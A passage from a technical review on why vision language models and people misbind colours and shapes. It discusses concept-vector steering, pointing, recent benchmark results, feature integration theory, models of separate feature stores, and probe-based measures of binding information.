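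A cleaner version of the split would use three canvases, each blank except for one pair at its original size and place. This would remove the other objects without changing detail or location. A gain in accuracy would then be much better evidence that objects in one image interfere in the encoder.

### Overlap inside the models

We can only infer from the behavioural results that the codes overlap. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. For each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, they made 81 images of a single object in different positions. They averaged the activation vectors of the patches containing the object, taken at the input to the language model. Then they subtracted the overall average, to remove what all objects have in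 common, and scaled the result to length one to get what they call a concept vector.

A vector obtained like this might be a by-product that has no influence on the model's answers. To test this, Savietto and colleagues used steering, a method that changes a model's activity and records how its answers change. If a is the concept vector for a red square and b the one for a blue triangle, they replaced every activation vector h in the image with

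h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

The product h · a measures how far h extends in the direction of a. If a patch has 3 units of "red square", for example, the operation removes them and adds 3 units of "blue triangle". Steering succeeds only if the model then reports a blue triangle, reports no red square, and still reports a third object that shares no feature with the other two. It succeeded 78% of the time in Qwen, 75% in Gemma and 36% in InternVL.

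Vectors for colours alone worked even on photographs. After Savietto and colleagues replaced "red" with "blue", Qwen described a red rose as blue, and such replacements succeeded in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Shapes were much harder to change in photographs, with success rates of 1% to 26%. Savietto and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect the 36 combinations. These were right at least 98% of the time. But steering along the directions they had learned succeeded in at most 2% of cases, so a classifier can evidently find a pattern that the model hardly uses.

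The concept vectors were clearly compositional, as objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither. To test whether this similarity is associated with errors, Savietto and colleagues showed the models images with 2 to 40 distractors and asked whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, they found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's. They sorted the images into bins by this similarity and calculated the accuracy in each bin.

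Accuracy declined as the similarity rose. With the target present, the correlation was −0.90 for Qwen and InternVL and −0.97 for Gemma. With the target absent, it was −0.83 for Qwen, −0.88 for InternVL and −0.69 for Gemma. When the distractors were similar, the models more often missed a purple heart or reported one that was absent.

These correlations are strong partly because the images are binned, and averaging over many images removes most of the variation that similarity does not explain. Suppose accuracy falls linearly from 100% for the least similar distractors to 70% for the most similar, with the images spread evenly over the range. The correlation across bins is then −1, but the correlation between similarity and success on individual images is only about −0.24. The binned correlations show that accuracy changes regularly with similarity, but they give little indication of how much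 of the models' failure similarity explains.

The similarity measure also makes coarser distinctions than its decimal values suggest. Two concept vectors are similar mainly to the extent that their objects share a feature, so the highest similarity in an image depends largely on whether any distractor has the target's colour or shape. Whether such a distractor is present might predict the errors almost as well as the similarity score does.

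In a task with colours alone, models had to say which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest in colour to another square. Savietto and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how far the score of its chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. Confidence correlated more strongly with the separation between the colours' concept vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with their separation in hue (0.60 to 0.66), so the internal geometry accounts for some variation in confidence that hue does not. But the task mostly tests whether a model can tell similar colours apart, so it supports the curse of generalization more than any claim about pairing colours with shapes.

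This study gives much better evidence for reuse than the behavioural experiments do. A vector measured from a red square on its own still has the expected effect when a red square appears among many other objects. The evidence for simultaneous use is weaker, because the vectors come from images with only one object, and in a crowded image different objects mostly occupy different patches. The link between overlap and errors is also only a correlation, because steering changes which object the model reports without changing how much the concept vectors overlap. The case for interference would be stronger if pushing two concept vectors further apart made the model confuse the objects less.

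### Pointing to one object at a time

The similarity analysis by Haputhanthri and colleagues used 16 combinations of four colours and four letters. Qwen2.5-VL's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the ideal compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the ideal conjunctive one. In the compositional pattern, each combination has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with combinations that share one feature and 0 with the rest. In the conjunctive pattern, each combination has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with all others. The two ideal patterns correlate with each other at 0.63, because each combination is identical to itself in both. A purely compositional code would therefore also correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so Qwen2.5-VL's result is not evidence that its code is partly conjunctive.

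The older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.83 and 0.56. Gemma 3 scored 0.62 and 0.46, which fits neither pattern well. Savietto and colleagues did find a clean compositional structure in Gemma 3, possibly because they subtracted what all objects had in common and looked only at the encoder's output.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then examined attention during visual search. Each 50-object image contained the target and roughly equal numbers of distractors that shared its colour, its shape or neither. Qwen2.5-VL directed more attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared neither. This comes closer to simultaneous use than anything else in the three studies, because attention sums information from several objects at a single token position. But any search guided by features will favour such distractors, whether it succeeds or fails. The figures are averages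 over images and do not compare correct answers with errors, so they do not show whether the extra attention causes the mistakes.

People can avoid binding errors by attending to objects one at a time, which psychologists call serial processing. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether models can avoid them by pointing. A pointing model writes down an object's coordinates, describes the object, moves on to the next and answers at the end.

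Haputhanthri and colleagues began with Molmo, an open model already trained to point. As it wrote the coordinates of each object, its internal attention focused on that object, although its training had never required this. The researchers then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. The model tended to write the coordinates of the other object, which shows that the attention pattern controlled the output. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model then continued from where it had been before the change, not from the earlier object, so it must have kept some record of the objects it had already counted.

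Next they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search images, one to point before answering and the other to answer immediately. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target, but only the pointing version remained accurate when the image contained several copies of the target, which should make the task easier. Training also increased the pointing version's attention to the target and greatly reduced its attention to the distractors.

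The counting results were similar. After training on up to ten objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. That drop is less striking given that the direct version had never had to give a number above ten in training. With real photographs, both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

Besides guiding attention, pointing leaves a written list in which each object has its own token positions, with its colour next to its shape. This list works rather like a set of slots, which alone might prevent errors. Some of the control experiments are evidence against this. A version that wrote the same descriptions with dots instead of coordinates did worse, as did a version that gave the coordinates after the description. Campbell and colleagues also told their models to describe every object in the search and counting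 tasks, and the errors still occurred.

Haputhanthri and colleagues believe the codes were still compositional once the errors had gone, but the similarities they report come from models without this training. Their argument relies on the pointing version's ability to find combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets during training. Those combinations may not have been new to the model. In one training example they print, the model has to describe several blue Fs before it reaches the target, a blue H, yet a blue F is also one of the supposedly unseen test targets. Success on these targets is therefore weak evidence that the codes were still compositional.

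It is still likely that the codes stayed compositional, since training on 2,000 images for one task is unlikely to replace the codes a model uses for everything else. Repeating the similarity analysis on the trained model would take little effort and would show whether they did. If they did, this would be the best support so far for the claim that compositional codes cause errors only when a model uses them for several objects at once. Pointing would have made the model use the codes for one object at a time, while still reusing the same codes across objects. The result would not show that an object's colour and shape share a single store, because attending to one object at a time would help just as much if the two were in separate groups of units.

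Serial steps may not be the only remedy. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-4o to say which quarter of an image contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, directly and without first pointing to anything. Training on a hundred examples with up to 49 distractors substantially improved the model's performance, and the improvement carried over to displays with 50 to 99 distractors. The task did, however, require the model to combine line segments rather than match colours to shapes.

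### Whether the errors persist in 2026

In simple displays, the strongest models now make very few mistakes. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked six model configurations whether there was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, 54%, both close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%, or 98% when it could reason before answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored 98%. All six configurations were perfect when colour alone identified the target. Each 32-letter figure comes from only 50 displays, so 98% means one error, and the true error rate could easily be three times as high.

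Nearly all the errors were misses. GPT-4o scored 50% with almost no false alarms, so it said "no" to nearly every display. A binding error in the strict sense requires reporting a wrong combination, such as a red T where there are only red Ls and black Ts. Wick's experiment therefore contains hardly any binding errors, even for the weakest models. Its displays also allow models to use the shortcut through feature totals.

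The number of tokens a model generates before its answer is some evidence of whether it needs serial processing. In Wick's counts, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each additional letter when a red T was present, and practically none when colour alone was enough to find the target. People similarly take longer over a conjunction search when the display has more items. Blurring the letters made little difference to the token counts, so the extra tokens were probably not due to difficulty in making out small shapes. However, Opus 4.8 was just as accurate with a median of about five tokens in total, too few to go through 32 letters in writing. It may attend to the letters one by one internally, or its codes may contain enough pairing information to make that unnecessary.

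Lighter models still fail in large displays. Zhang and colleagues tested 2025 versions of three such models without reasoning. Error rates were 40% to 50% on the hardest conjunctions as displays grew towards 256 objects, and under 5% when the target had a unique colour. Some of the errors came from a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the image, mostly "present" in one condition and mostly "absent" in another. The models also missed about half the targets in the largest displays when the target differed from the distractors only in surface texture, a task that requires no binding. Even a very high failure rate in crowded displays is therefore not enough to diagnose a binding problem.

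Counting has improved less clearly. In Wick's test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 counted up to four Ts among Ls with 97% and 99% accuracy. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used more varied questions, and no model tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, counted objects in images correctly more than 60% of the time. The questions came from students asked to find problems that the models of October 2025 got wrong, so these results overstate how often models miscount in ordinary use.

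Models can also make binding errors when they generate images, by giving one person's features to another. *MultiBind* (2026) reports that two open models, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and OmniGen2, swapped faces in 17% and 18% of cases. The proprietary models Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 got the subjects' appearance right more than 94% of the time.

The best evidence that binding errors persist in recent vision language models still comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested seven models on photographs of rows of objects. In all but Gemini-3.5-Flash, misbindings outnumbered wrong answers that matched nothing in the row. The rows held far fewer objects than the 32-letter displays that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 searched almost without error, but the objects were all of one kind and the models had to keep track of which was which.

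## The view that binding errors show separate stores

Psychologists were producing binding errors in people decades before anyone tested a vision language model on coloured letters, and the best-known account of these errors counts against a shared medium. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, held that the visual system at first analyses at least some dimensions, such as colour and shape, in "functionally independent systems". If one system registers red and green while another registers a square and a circle, each colour must then be matched with the right shape. On this view, people see an illusory conjunction when that matching goes wrong.

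### Letters that trade colours

In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman describes one of the experiments, in which she and Schmidt flashed up two digits and several coloured letters for about a fifth of a second. People had to report the digits first, which kept them from attending to the letters one by one. They then reported any coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of trials they gave a letter the colour of a different letter, nearly as often as they got a combination right.

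Some of those reports must have been guesses, since someone who sees an N but misses its colour may happen to name the colour of another letter. Treisman and Schmidt therefore compared conjunction errors, which recombine features from the display, with feature errors, which bring in a feature that was absent. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, explains how this worked in a search task. Each display had three coloured letters between black digits, and there were five possible letters and five possible colours. If the N is green, two of the four wrong colours are in the display and two are not, so guessing should produce equal numbers of conjunction and feature errors.

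Suppose the target was a red N. A conjunction display might contain a green N, a red X and a blue S, and a feature display a green N, a brown X and a blue S. Mistaking green for red would cause a false alarm in either display, but only in the conjunction display could people combine the N with the red of the X. People wrongly reported the target in 35% of conjunction displays and 22% of feature displays, and correctly reported it in 68% of the displays that contained it. The 13-point difference, a little over a third of the false alarms on conjunction displays, needs some explanation other than misperceived features.

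Even with their attention on the digits, people linked colours to shapes some of the time. They said yes to 68% of displays with a red N and 35% of displays with a green N and a red X. Both displays contain red and an N, so people who had registered only which features were present would have said yes equally often to both. On the simplifying assumption that on each trial people either knew the pairing and answered correctly, or lacked it and said yes at the same rate to both displays, they knew the pairing on about a third of trials (0.68 − 0.35 = 0.33).

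People might have said yes because they had noticed red and noticed an N, without ever seeing a red N. To test this, Treisman and Schmidt showed people five coloured letters and asked whether any two matched in both colour and shape. The number of recombinations that could create a false match predicted people's errors, independently of how many features matched overall.

In a further experiment, the objects were circles and triangles that also differed in colour, in size and in whether they were filled. Similarity between objects did not affect the errors. People were as likely to report a large triangle filled with the blue of a small outline circle as one filled with the blue of another large triangle. Treisman considers this quite strong evidence that the visual system codes colour separately from its spatial layout. The result is also some evidence against one kind of crosstalk, in which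 a shape serves as the tag for retrieving a colour, because similar tags should make confusions more frequent. But it is a null result, and it does not show whether similar colours change places more often than dissimilar ones.

### Crowded letters and distant ones

When Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task, conjunction errors no longer outnumbered feature errors, which suggested that conjunction errors depend on a lack of attention. But according to a later study, *Illusory conjunctions*, the two conditions also differed in how long the display lasted, how certain people were of the location and how soon they could report. With those differences removed, conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors whether or not people had a demanding second task.

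After designing the two-pathway network for recognising several objects at once, Henderson and McClelland studied the human errors. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (2020) reports that several of their first experiments produced no illusory conjunctions, although they had met the conditions that the theory requires. They argue that the literature has treated two different effects as one. In most studies, the objects were so close together that they crowded each other, making each hard to identify. Errors from crowding occur even with long exposures and no second task. A smaller group of studies found errors between objects too far apart for crowding, some of them on opposite sides of the visual field.

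Henderson and McClelland could reproduce the long-distance errors by closely following an earlier design with two digits and two letters. Under the attention theory, these errors should occur only when both letters lie in the attended region between the digits. But the errors depended mainly on the position of the letter that people had to report. They were common when that letter lay just inside a nearby digit, and the position of the letter that supplied the wrong colour was largely irrelevant. Memory played some part, because errors became less frequent when people reported the letter before the digits. However, people still made some errors when they learned the reporting order only after the display.

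Crowding is interference between neighbours, which one would expect if nearby objects use the same local units. Much of the human evidence for illusory conjunctions may therefore support a shared medium better than it supports separate stores. Shared local units are a less likely explanation when a colour crosses from one side of the visual field to the other, because most early visual processing happens separately for each region, through small receptive fields. The case for separate stores is strongest for these rarer errors.

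### Feature maps and a map of locations

The theory behind the experiments is feature integration theory. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to the objects in a display one at a time when telling them apart requires a combination of separable features. Separate modules register colour, orientation, motion and other properties across the whole visual field at once, and all connect to a master map of locations. When attention selects a place on this map, the features there, such as red and horizontal, enter a temporary representation of one object. If attention is spread over the whole field, the observer can know which features are present but not which belong to the same object.

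The modules are separate in function. Treisman says that they need not be in different parts of the brain, although some anatomical specialisation exists.

Search times were part of the evidence. People found a target with a unique colour equally fast however many other objects there were. When they looked for a green T among other green letters and Ts of another colour, each additional letter added about 60 milliseconds, and the slope was twice as steep when the target was absent, as expected if people checked the letters one at a time and stopped at the target, on average halfway through. People also took longer to find a target that might be blue, large or horizontal than one whose distinguishing feature they already knew, as if they had to consult several modules in turn.

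A more direct test is to ask people both what they saw and where it was. If features are registered apart from their places, people should sometimes know a feature without knowing its place. Treisman and Gelade briefly showed a grid of red Os and blue Xs that contained either an orange letter or an H. When people misplaced the target by more than one square, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time. Chance was 50%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer on about 40% of these trials. When the target was a red X or a blue O, which can be identified only by its combination of features, people who got the place wrong identified it no better than chance.

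Some later findings fit the theory less well. In displays with very distinct features, people found combinations of colour and size quickly but combinations of motion and orientation slowly. Treisman notes that this is roughly the reverse of what physiology would suggest. Many individual neurons respond to both motion and orientation, while colour and motion seem to travel in different pathways, yet combinations of colour and motion are relatively easy to find. She suggests that people in such displays may reject a whole set of distractors at once, such as everything that moves left and right, without joining the features of any single object.

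Prinzmetal found that grouping also partly constrains how unattended features recombine. People looked for a plus sign among two lines of circles, some of which contained a vertical or a horizontal stroke. They reported a plus that was not there on 22% of trials when one vertical and one horizontal stroke were in the same line, and on 15% when the strokes were equally far apart but in different lines. When both strokes had the same orientation, and so could not make a plus, the rates were 7% and 5% respectively. So the strokes that formed an illusory plus kept some information about the group they came from, which a pure list of features would not contain.

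### Brain damage and delays in perception

If a map of locations ties features together, damage to that map should leave people able to see features but unable to combine them. Bálint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, comes close to this. Patients typically report only one object in a scene. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a patient who could read a word but could not correctly report the colour of its ink. Another said that an opaque yellow water pitcher looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She got the shape and colour right but attributed the colour to a liquid inside.

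Neither case is a typical binding error, since no second object supplied the wrong feature. But *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* reports that patients with damage to both parietal lobes also misbind features frequently. According to *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, parietal damage leads people to join features that are far apart, while healthy people usually join only nearby ones. This pattern would be expected if the location map were failing. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, concedes that the theory has critical limitations but defends it as a framework for such losses of conscious perception.

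In other patients, brain damage can impair colour vision, the perception of motion or the perception of form, apparently while sparing much of the rest. *Parallel Distractor Rejection* takes these cases as convincing evidence of systems that are at least partly independent. They show one store failing without the other, which an illusory conjunction cannot show because both features are still perceived.

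Timing offers another way to show independence. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki and his colleague Konstantinos Moutoussis reported that people perceive the colour of a stimulus before its motion or orientation. Suppose a surface changes from red to green just as it reverses from moving up to moving down. If people perceive the new colour first, they briefly pair green with upward motion, although the surface was never green while it moved up. The mismatch comes entirely from the different delays, since there is no other object present to interfere.

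Zeki concluded that each specialised visual area produces its own conscious content when it finishes processing. He called these contents micro-consciousnesses, and held that what we take for a single visual consciousness is made up of several, spread over different places and times. *Non-binding relationship between visual features* explores a related possibility, that individual cells in the sensory cortex do not bind features to one another, or that perception is unaffected if they do. According to the paper, even a cell that responds to colour, form and orientation together would need some way of combining signals that take different amounts of time to process.

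The delays are good evidence that the brain processes colour and motion separately at some stage. They are weaker evidence of separate stores, because a single group of units could represent a colour early and a direction of motion later. Inferring several consciousnesses from the delays also requires assuming that a content becomes conscious as soon as its own area has processed it. The delays would look the same if a later stage had to collect the contents first and received the colour sooner than the motion.

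### Two stores with nothing between them

In a very small model of the theory's central idea, one store contains {red, green} and another contains {square, circle}. Each store is accurate, but nothing links them, so the contents of both stay the same if the two objects swap colours.

The model therefore makes exactly the same errors as the four-unit network, and an experiment that records only which scenes a system confuses cannot distinguish the two. So ambiguity, as opposed to crosstalk, is not evidence of whether colour and shape occupy one medium or two.

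Johnston and Freedman, in *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli*, work out the general case. Their example is a dog and a cat. The auditory system represents a bark and a meow, the visual system represents the two animals, and some later process has to decide which sound belongs to which. With N objects there are N! possible ways to match the two lists. If the two regions have nothing in common, all of them are equally likely, and the probability of an assignment error is

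P(error) = 1 − 1/N!

This is 50% for two objects, 83% for three and 96% for four.

The regions can do better only if they share some information, such as where each animal is. The best strategy is then to choose the matching that makes the two sets of positions agree most closely. A mistake occurs when noise makes two objects trade places in one region's estimates but not in the other's. Let D₁ and D₂ be the variances of the two regions' position estimates, and let the objects be spread evenly over a line of length s. Johnston and Freedman show that the error rate is then at most about

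P(error) ≈ [N(N − 1)/2] × 2√(D₁ + D₂) / (s√π)

The first factor is the number of pairs of objects that could trade places. The table shows the formula's results for two noise levels. The noise level is the typical error in each region's estimate, divided by the line's length.

| Objects | Nothing in common | Position shared, 2% noise | Position shared, 0.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 0.8% |
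| 3 | 83% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 96% | 19% | 4.8% |

Even a rough common position removes most of the errors, and the rest should mostly involve objects with similar positions. Memory experiments give this prediction some support, since people report the colour of the wrong item more often when the items were close neighbours. The model also shows how separate stores can produce an error rate that rises with the number of objects, a pattern that might otherwise look like crowding in a single medium.

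A brain may split its representations despite this risk because splitting can reduce the total error. Johnston and Freedman compared codes for objects with eight features that used one, two or three regions, with the same total number of neurons and the same total activity. Each pair of regions had to represent at least one feature in common. With few neurons or a lot of noise, a single region made the smallest total error. With more neurons and less noise, two or three regions did better, although the differences were fairly small. The number of neurons needed to cover all combinations of features finely grows exponentially with the number of features in a code, and beyond a certain point the precision gained by splitting outweighs the occasional wrong assignment. So a well-designed system could have separate stores and make some binding errors because of them.

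There is a complication, though, for anyone who wants to infer separate sets of units from such errors. Johnston and Freedman speak of regions mainly for convenience. They state that the same principles apply if two kinds of feature occupy different subspaces of one population, meaning different directions in the activity of the same neurons. The four-unit network can illustrate this. Replace its units with these, where each word stands for the number of objects with that feature:

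unit 1 = red + square

unit 2 = red − square

unit 3 = green + circle

unit 4 = green − circle

A red square with a green circle and a green square with a red circle now both give (2,0,2,0). The ambiguity remains, but no unit represents only colour or only shape any more, so dividing up the units would not put colour on one machine and shape on another. A readout can still recover either colour or shape without the other by adding and subtracting the units' activity, and in that sense the two are still separate.

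### Do brains separate features at all?

The whole approach assumes that the visual system separates an object's features and then has to recombine them. In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) reject this assumption. They argue that the visual cortex represents patterns of features that naturally occur together, and that the binding problem may be an artefact of the theory.

Part of their evidence is that visual neurons commonly respond to several features. In the visual cortex of ferrets, for example, neurons that earlier work had classified as orientation-selective also responded to particular combinations of motion direction and speed. They also re-examine the famous patients. L.M., the standard case of motion blindness, could still detect slow movement and had trouble with some shapes. M.S., the standard case of colour blindness from brain damage, also had difficulty recognising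 objects and faces.

Their own group tested more than 300 stroke patients on colour, shape, contrast, location, orientation, glossiness, motion and texture. They found no consistent relation between a deficit in any of these and damage to a particular brain region, including the regions that textbooks assign to colour and motion. The method was sensitive enough to detect the well-known link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field.

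This is a serious problem for the idea that each feature has its own place in the cortex, and it weakens the evidence from the selective losses. It is less of a problem for Treisman, who required only that the modules function separately. Neurons with mixed responses do not remove the need for binding. Every unit in the modified four-unit network responds to both a colour and a shape. Unit 1 responds to a red square with an activity of 2, to a red circle or a green square with 1, and to a green circle with 0. Someone who recorded from it while showing single objects might well call it a red-square detector, but the network still confuses the two scenes. To preserve the pairing, a unit's response to a combination must differ from the sum of its responses to the parts, as with the unit that O'Reilly and Busby added for three particular combinations. Recordings with one object at a time can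 reveal such units, but only if the experimenter checks for this difference.

Scholte and de Haan also appeal to artificial networks, writing that deep networks do not suffer from the binding problem because they never separate features. That is hard to reconcile with the binding errors of vision language models, or with Huang and colleagues' failure to recover binding information from an encoder's summary vector. It better describes networks that classify one main object per picture, where a wrong pairing of features would seldom be noticed. In *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, Arnold (2026) instead objects that such networks may be largely irrelevant to human vision, because they do not face the same constraints as a biological system. He adds that Scholte and de Haan have made no attempt to explain the key evidence that a binding problem exists.

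They explain illusory conjunctions by saying that experimenters show arbitrary combinations very briefly, which deprives people of the regularities that normally guide vision. Such regularities can help, as in Johnston and Freedman's example, where anyone who knows cats can assign the meow to the cat without knowing where the sound came from. But that knowledge doesn't help match two barks to two unfamiliar dogs. Regularities also don't help with the red car and blue bicycle that Scholte and de Haan use to introduce the problem, because cars and bicycles come in both colours.

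Treisman also reports a test of whether expectations affect which features people join. People who expected a carrot were shown a blue one. They were no more likely to see it as orange when another object in the display was orange than when nothing was. She concluded that prior knowledge acts after features are joined, when the visual system compares the assembled object with memory. Scholte and de Haan may still be right that ordinary scenes demand much less binding than laboratory displays do. Illusory conjunctions would then be rare in daily life, but those that occur would still need an explanation.

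### Stores that all the objects share

Having separate stores for colour and shape does not determine how objects are arranged within each store. In feature integration theory, one colour module serves the entire visual field and uses the same machinery for the red of the square and the green of the circle. This reuse across objects is the second of the three senses of a shared medium.

There is some evidence that several objects use the same medium at once. Treisman describes displays in which a single item, such as a red circle, differs from everything around it and stands out immediately. If there are also red objects elsewhere, even some distance away, the circle becomes much harder to find, although its surroundings are unchanged. She infers that the early representation provides a pooled response, from which the observer can detect that some red is present but not where. This response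 combines several objects in one quantity, as the unit for red does in the four-unit network. The leading theory of separate stores therefore includes, inside each module, a medium that several objects share.

Treisman's version of the theory also requires the modules to share a master map of locations. The result 1 − 1/N! means that any system with separate stores must give them some common information or pair their contents by chance, unless it knows which features usually go together. A joint representation may also be necessary. Johnston and Freedman trained a network to combine the contents of two populations, each of which represented one feature unique to it and one feature common to both. When the populations connected directly to the output, the network did not learn to pair the features correctly. Networks with an intermediate layer that represented all three features together came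 close to the theoretical minimum error rate.

The two readings of a binding error are therefore compatible, and each gives half of the explanation for errors of ambiguity. Pairings become ambiguous only when several objects share each store and nothing links the two stores. Giving each object its own slot prevents the ambiguity, even if colour and shape stay in separate units within the slot. So does multiplying each colour by its shape, which links the two features even if all the objects still use the same units.

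## The view that bindings are stored but misread

On this third reading of binding errors, the network's representation pairs every colour with the right shape, but the readout fails to find or use that information correctly. The readout may select the wrong object, compress several objects into one small vector or lose track of the objects while reporting them. The error then reflects a limit of the readout, so it is poor evidence of how many media hold the objects. Gemini Ultra 1.5 seemed to make such errors when it listed all six objects in a picture correctly but gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the questions about a single feature.

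In one sense, this view is true of every network. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer of a deterministic network can hold more binding information than the layer before it, because each layer works only with what it receives. A clear picture shows which features belong to which object, so a network that pairs them wrongly started with the right pairing and later lost it or failed to use it. The view is a substantive claim only if it means that the pairings survive to a specified later stage, such as the output of the image encoder, in a form that the rest of the network can use.

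### Measuring binding information

Huang and colleagues compare a network's activity, Z, with the feature code F and the object code O, which list the features and the objects present in a scene. They define binding information as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the object code, the average number of bits needed to specify which objects are present. H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activity. A second version removes whatever the activity reveals about the features alone:

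I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction works because the object code determines the feature code.

A small example shows why the second version is needed. Suppose each scene contains two different objects chosen from a red square, a red circle, a green square and a green circle. There are six such scenes, and if they are equally likely, H(O) is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. In four of them the objects share a colour or a shape, and the feature code alone identifies the scene. For example, if the only features present are red, green and square, the objects must be a red square and a green square. The other two scenes contain all four features and differ only in which colour goes with which shape. The feature code therefore leaves one bit of uncertainty in a third of cases, or 0.33 bits on average, so H(F) is 2.25 bits.

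| What the activity contains | Binding information | Conditioned on features |
|---|---|---|
| The list of features | 2.25 bits (87%) | 0 bits (0%) |
| The list, and a clue to the pairing that is right 90% of the time | 2.43 bits (94%) | 0.18 bits (53%) |
| One unit per combination | 2.58 bits (100%) | 0.33 bits (100%) |

On the unconditioned measure, a bare list of features scores 87%, although it cannot distinguish two scenes that differ only in how the features are paired. The conditioned measure can also be misread. In the middle row, a readout that picks the right pairing nine times out of ten has only 53% of the binding information, so having half of the information does not mean getting half of the answers wrong.

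Nobody can calculate H(O | Z) directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a probe to predict the object code from the activity. The probe's cross-entropy loss equals H(O | Z) plus a penalty for any difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The loss is therefore at least H(O | Z), and H(O) minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information. Since the object code has about a trillion possible values in their main dataset, they use one probe for each possible object and add up the losses. Each probe also receives the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list, to account for dependencies between objects.

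The conditioned estimate also relies on a feature probe and is too high if that probe is poor, so it isn't strictly a minimum.

### One summary vector or many positions

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that produces one vector for each image patch and a summary vector for the whole image. Each picture contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, chosen from eight colours and eight shapes. The test pictures had sets of features and objects that did not occur in training. The percentages are shares of the maximum, which is 39.9 bits for the unconditioned measure and 32.9 bits for the conditioned one.

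| Input | Probe | Binding information | Conditioned on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All spatial positions | Attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The gap looks smaller when measured by accuracy. The best probe on the summary vector correctly judged whether an object was present about 90% of the time, and the probe on all positions about 99%. Always answering "absent" would be correct 72% of the time. Imperfect feature probes do not explain the gap, because the conditioned figures in the last two rows would still be about 37% and 91% if those probes had made no errors.

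The linear probe can only add up the units' activity with fixed weights, and it recovers practically nothing from the summary vector beyond a list of features. A quadratic probe can also multiply one unit's activity by another's, and it recovers more than a third of the pairing information from the same vector. How ambiguous the vector is therefore depends partly on the readout. A later layer that only adds would confuse scenes that a layer able to multiply could often tell apart, so the same error could count as missing or misread information, depending on which readout we allow.

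The probe on all positions has far more numbers to work with. It scores every position, takes an average weighted by those scores, and reads the object from that average. When the object was present, the highest score almost always fell on one of its own patches. Much of the binding information across positions may therefore simply be that an object's colour and shape are represented at the same place.

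Huang and colleagues also compared three encoders on several datasets. The input combined the summary vector with the average of all the spatial vectors. CLEVR contains images of computer-generated solids, and Visual Genome contains photographs with labelled objects. CLIP is an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives the conditioned measure.

| Encoder | Coloured shapes | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
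|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The figures for photographs are rougher, because the calculation assumes that objects occur independently of each other. None of the results comes close to 94%, even though every spatial position contributes to the average. The comparison is not controlled, because the datasets differ from the one in the main experiment, but the results are what one would expect if averaging merges objects that the separate positions kept apart.

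Some of the difficulty arises before the bindings are read out. When the camera in CLEVR was low and objects hid one another, DINOv2-Large retained 45% of the binding information, compared with 59% when the camera was high.

A vision language model normally passes the vectors for all positions to its language model, so it doesn't depend on the summary vector. Representations of objects at different positions may then first interfere with each other where attention combines the vectors from several positions into one. How often this happens depends on how well the language model can select the relevant position.

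### Tags that keep entities apart

Language models face the same problem in text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members:

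Alice + tag 0, France + tag 0, Bob + tag 1, Thailand + tag 1

To answer the question, the model looks for the country with the same tag as Bob.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. Then they added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the people's tags had the same effect, and exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more.

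Since the tags are added, they can only work if the items stay in separate vectors. Pool Alice and Bob into one vector and the tags no longer bind anything, because

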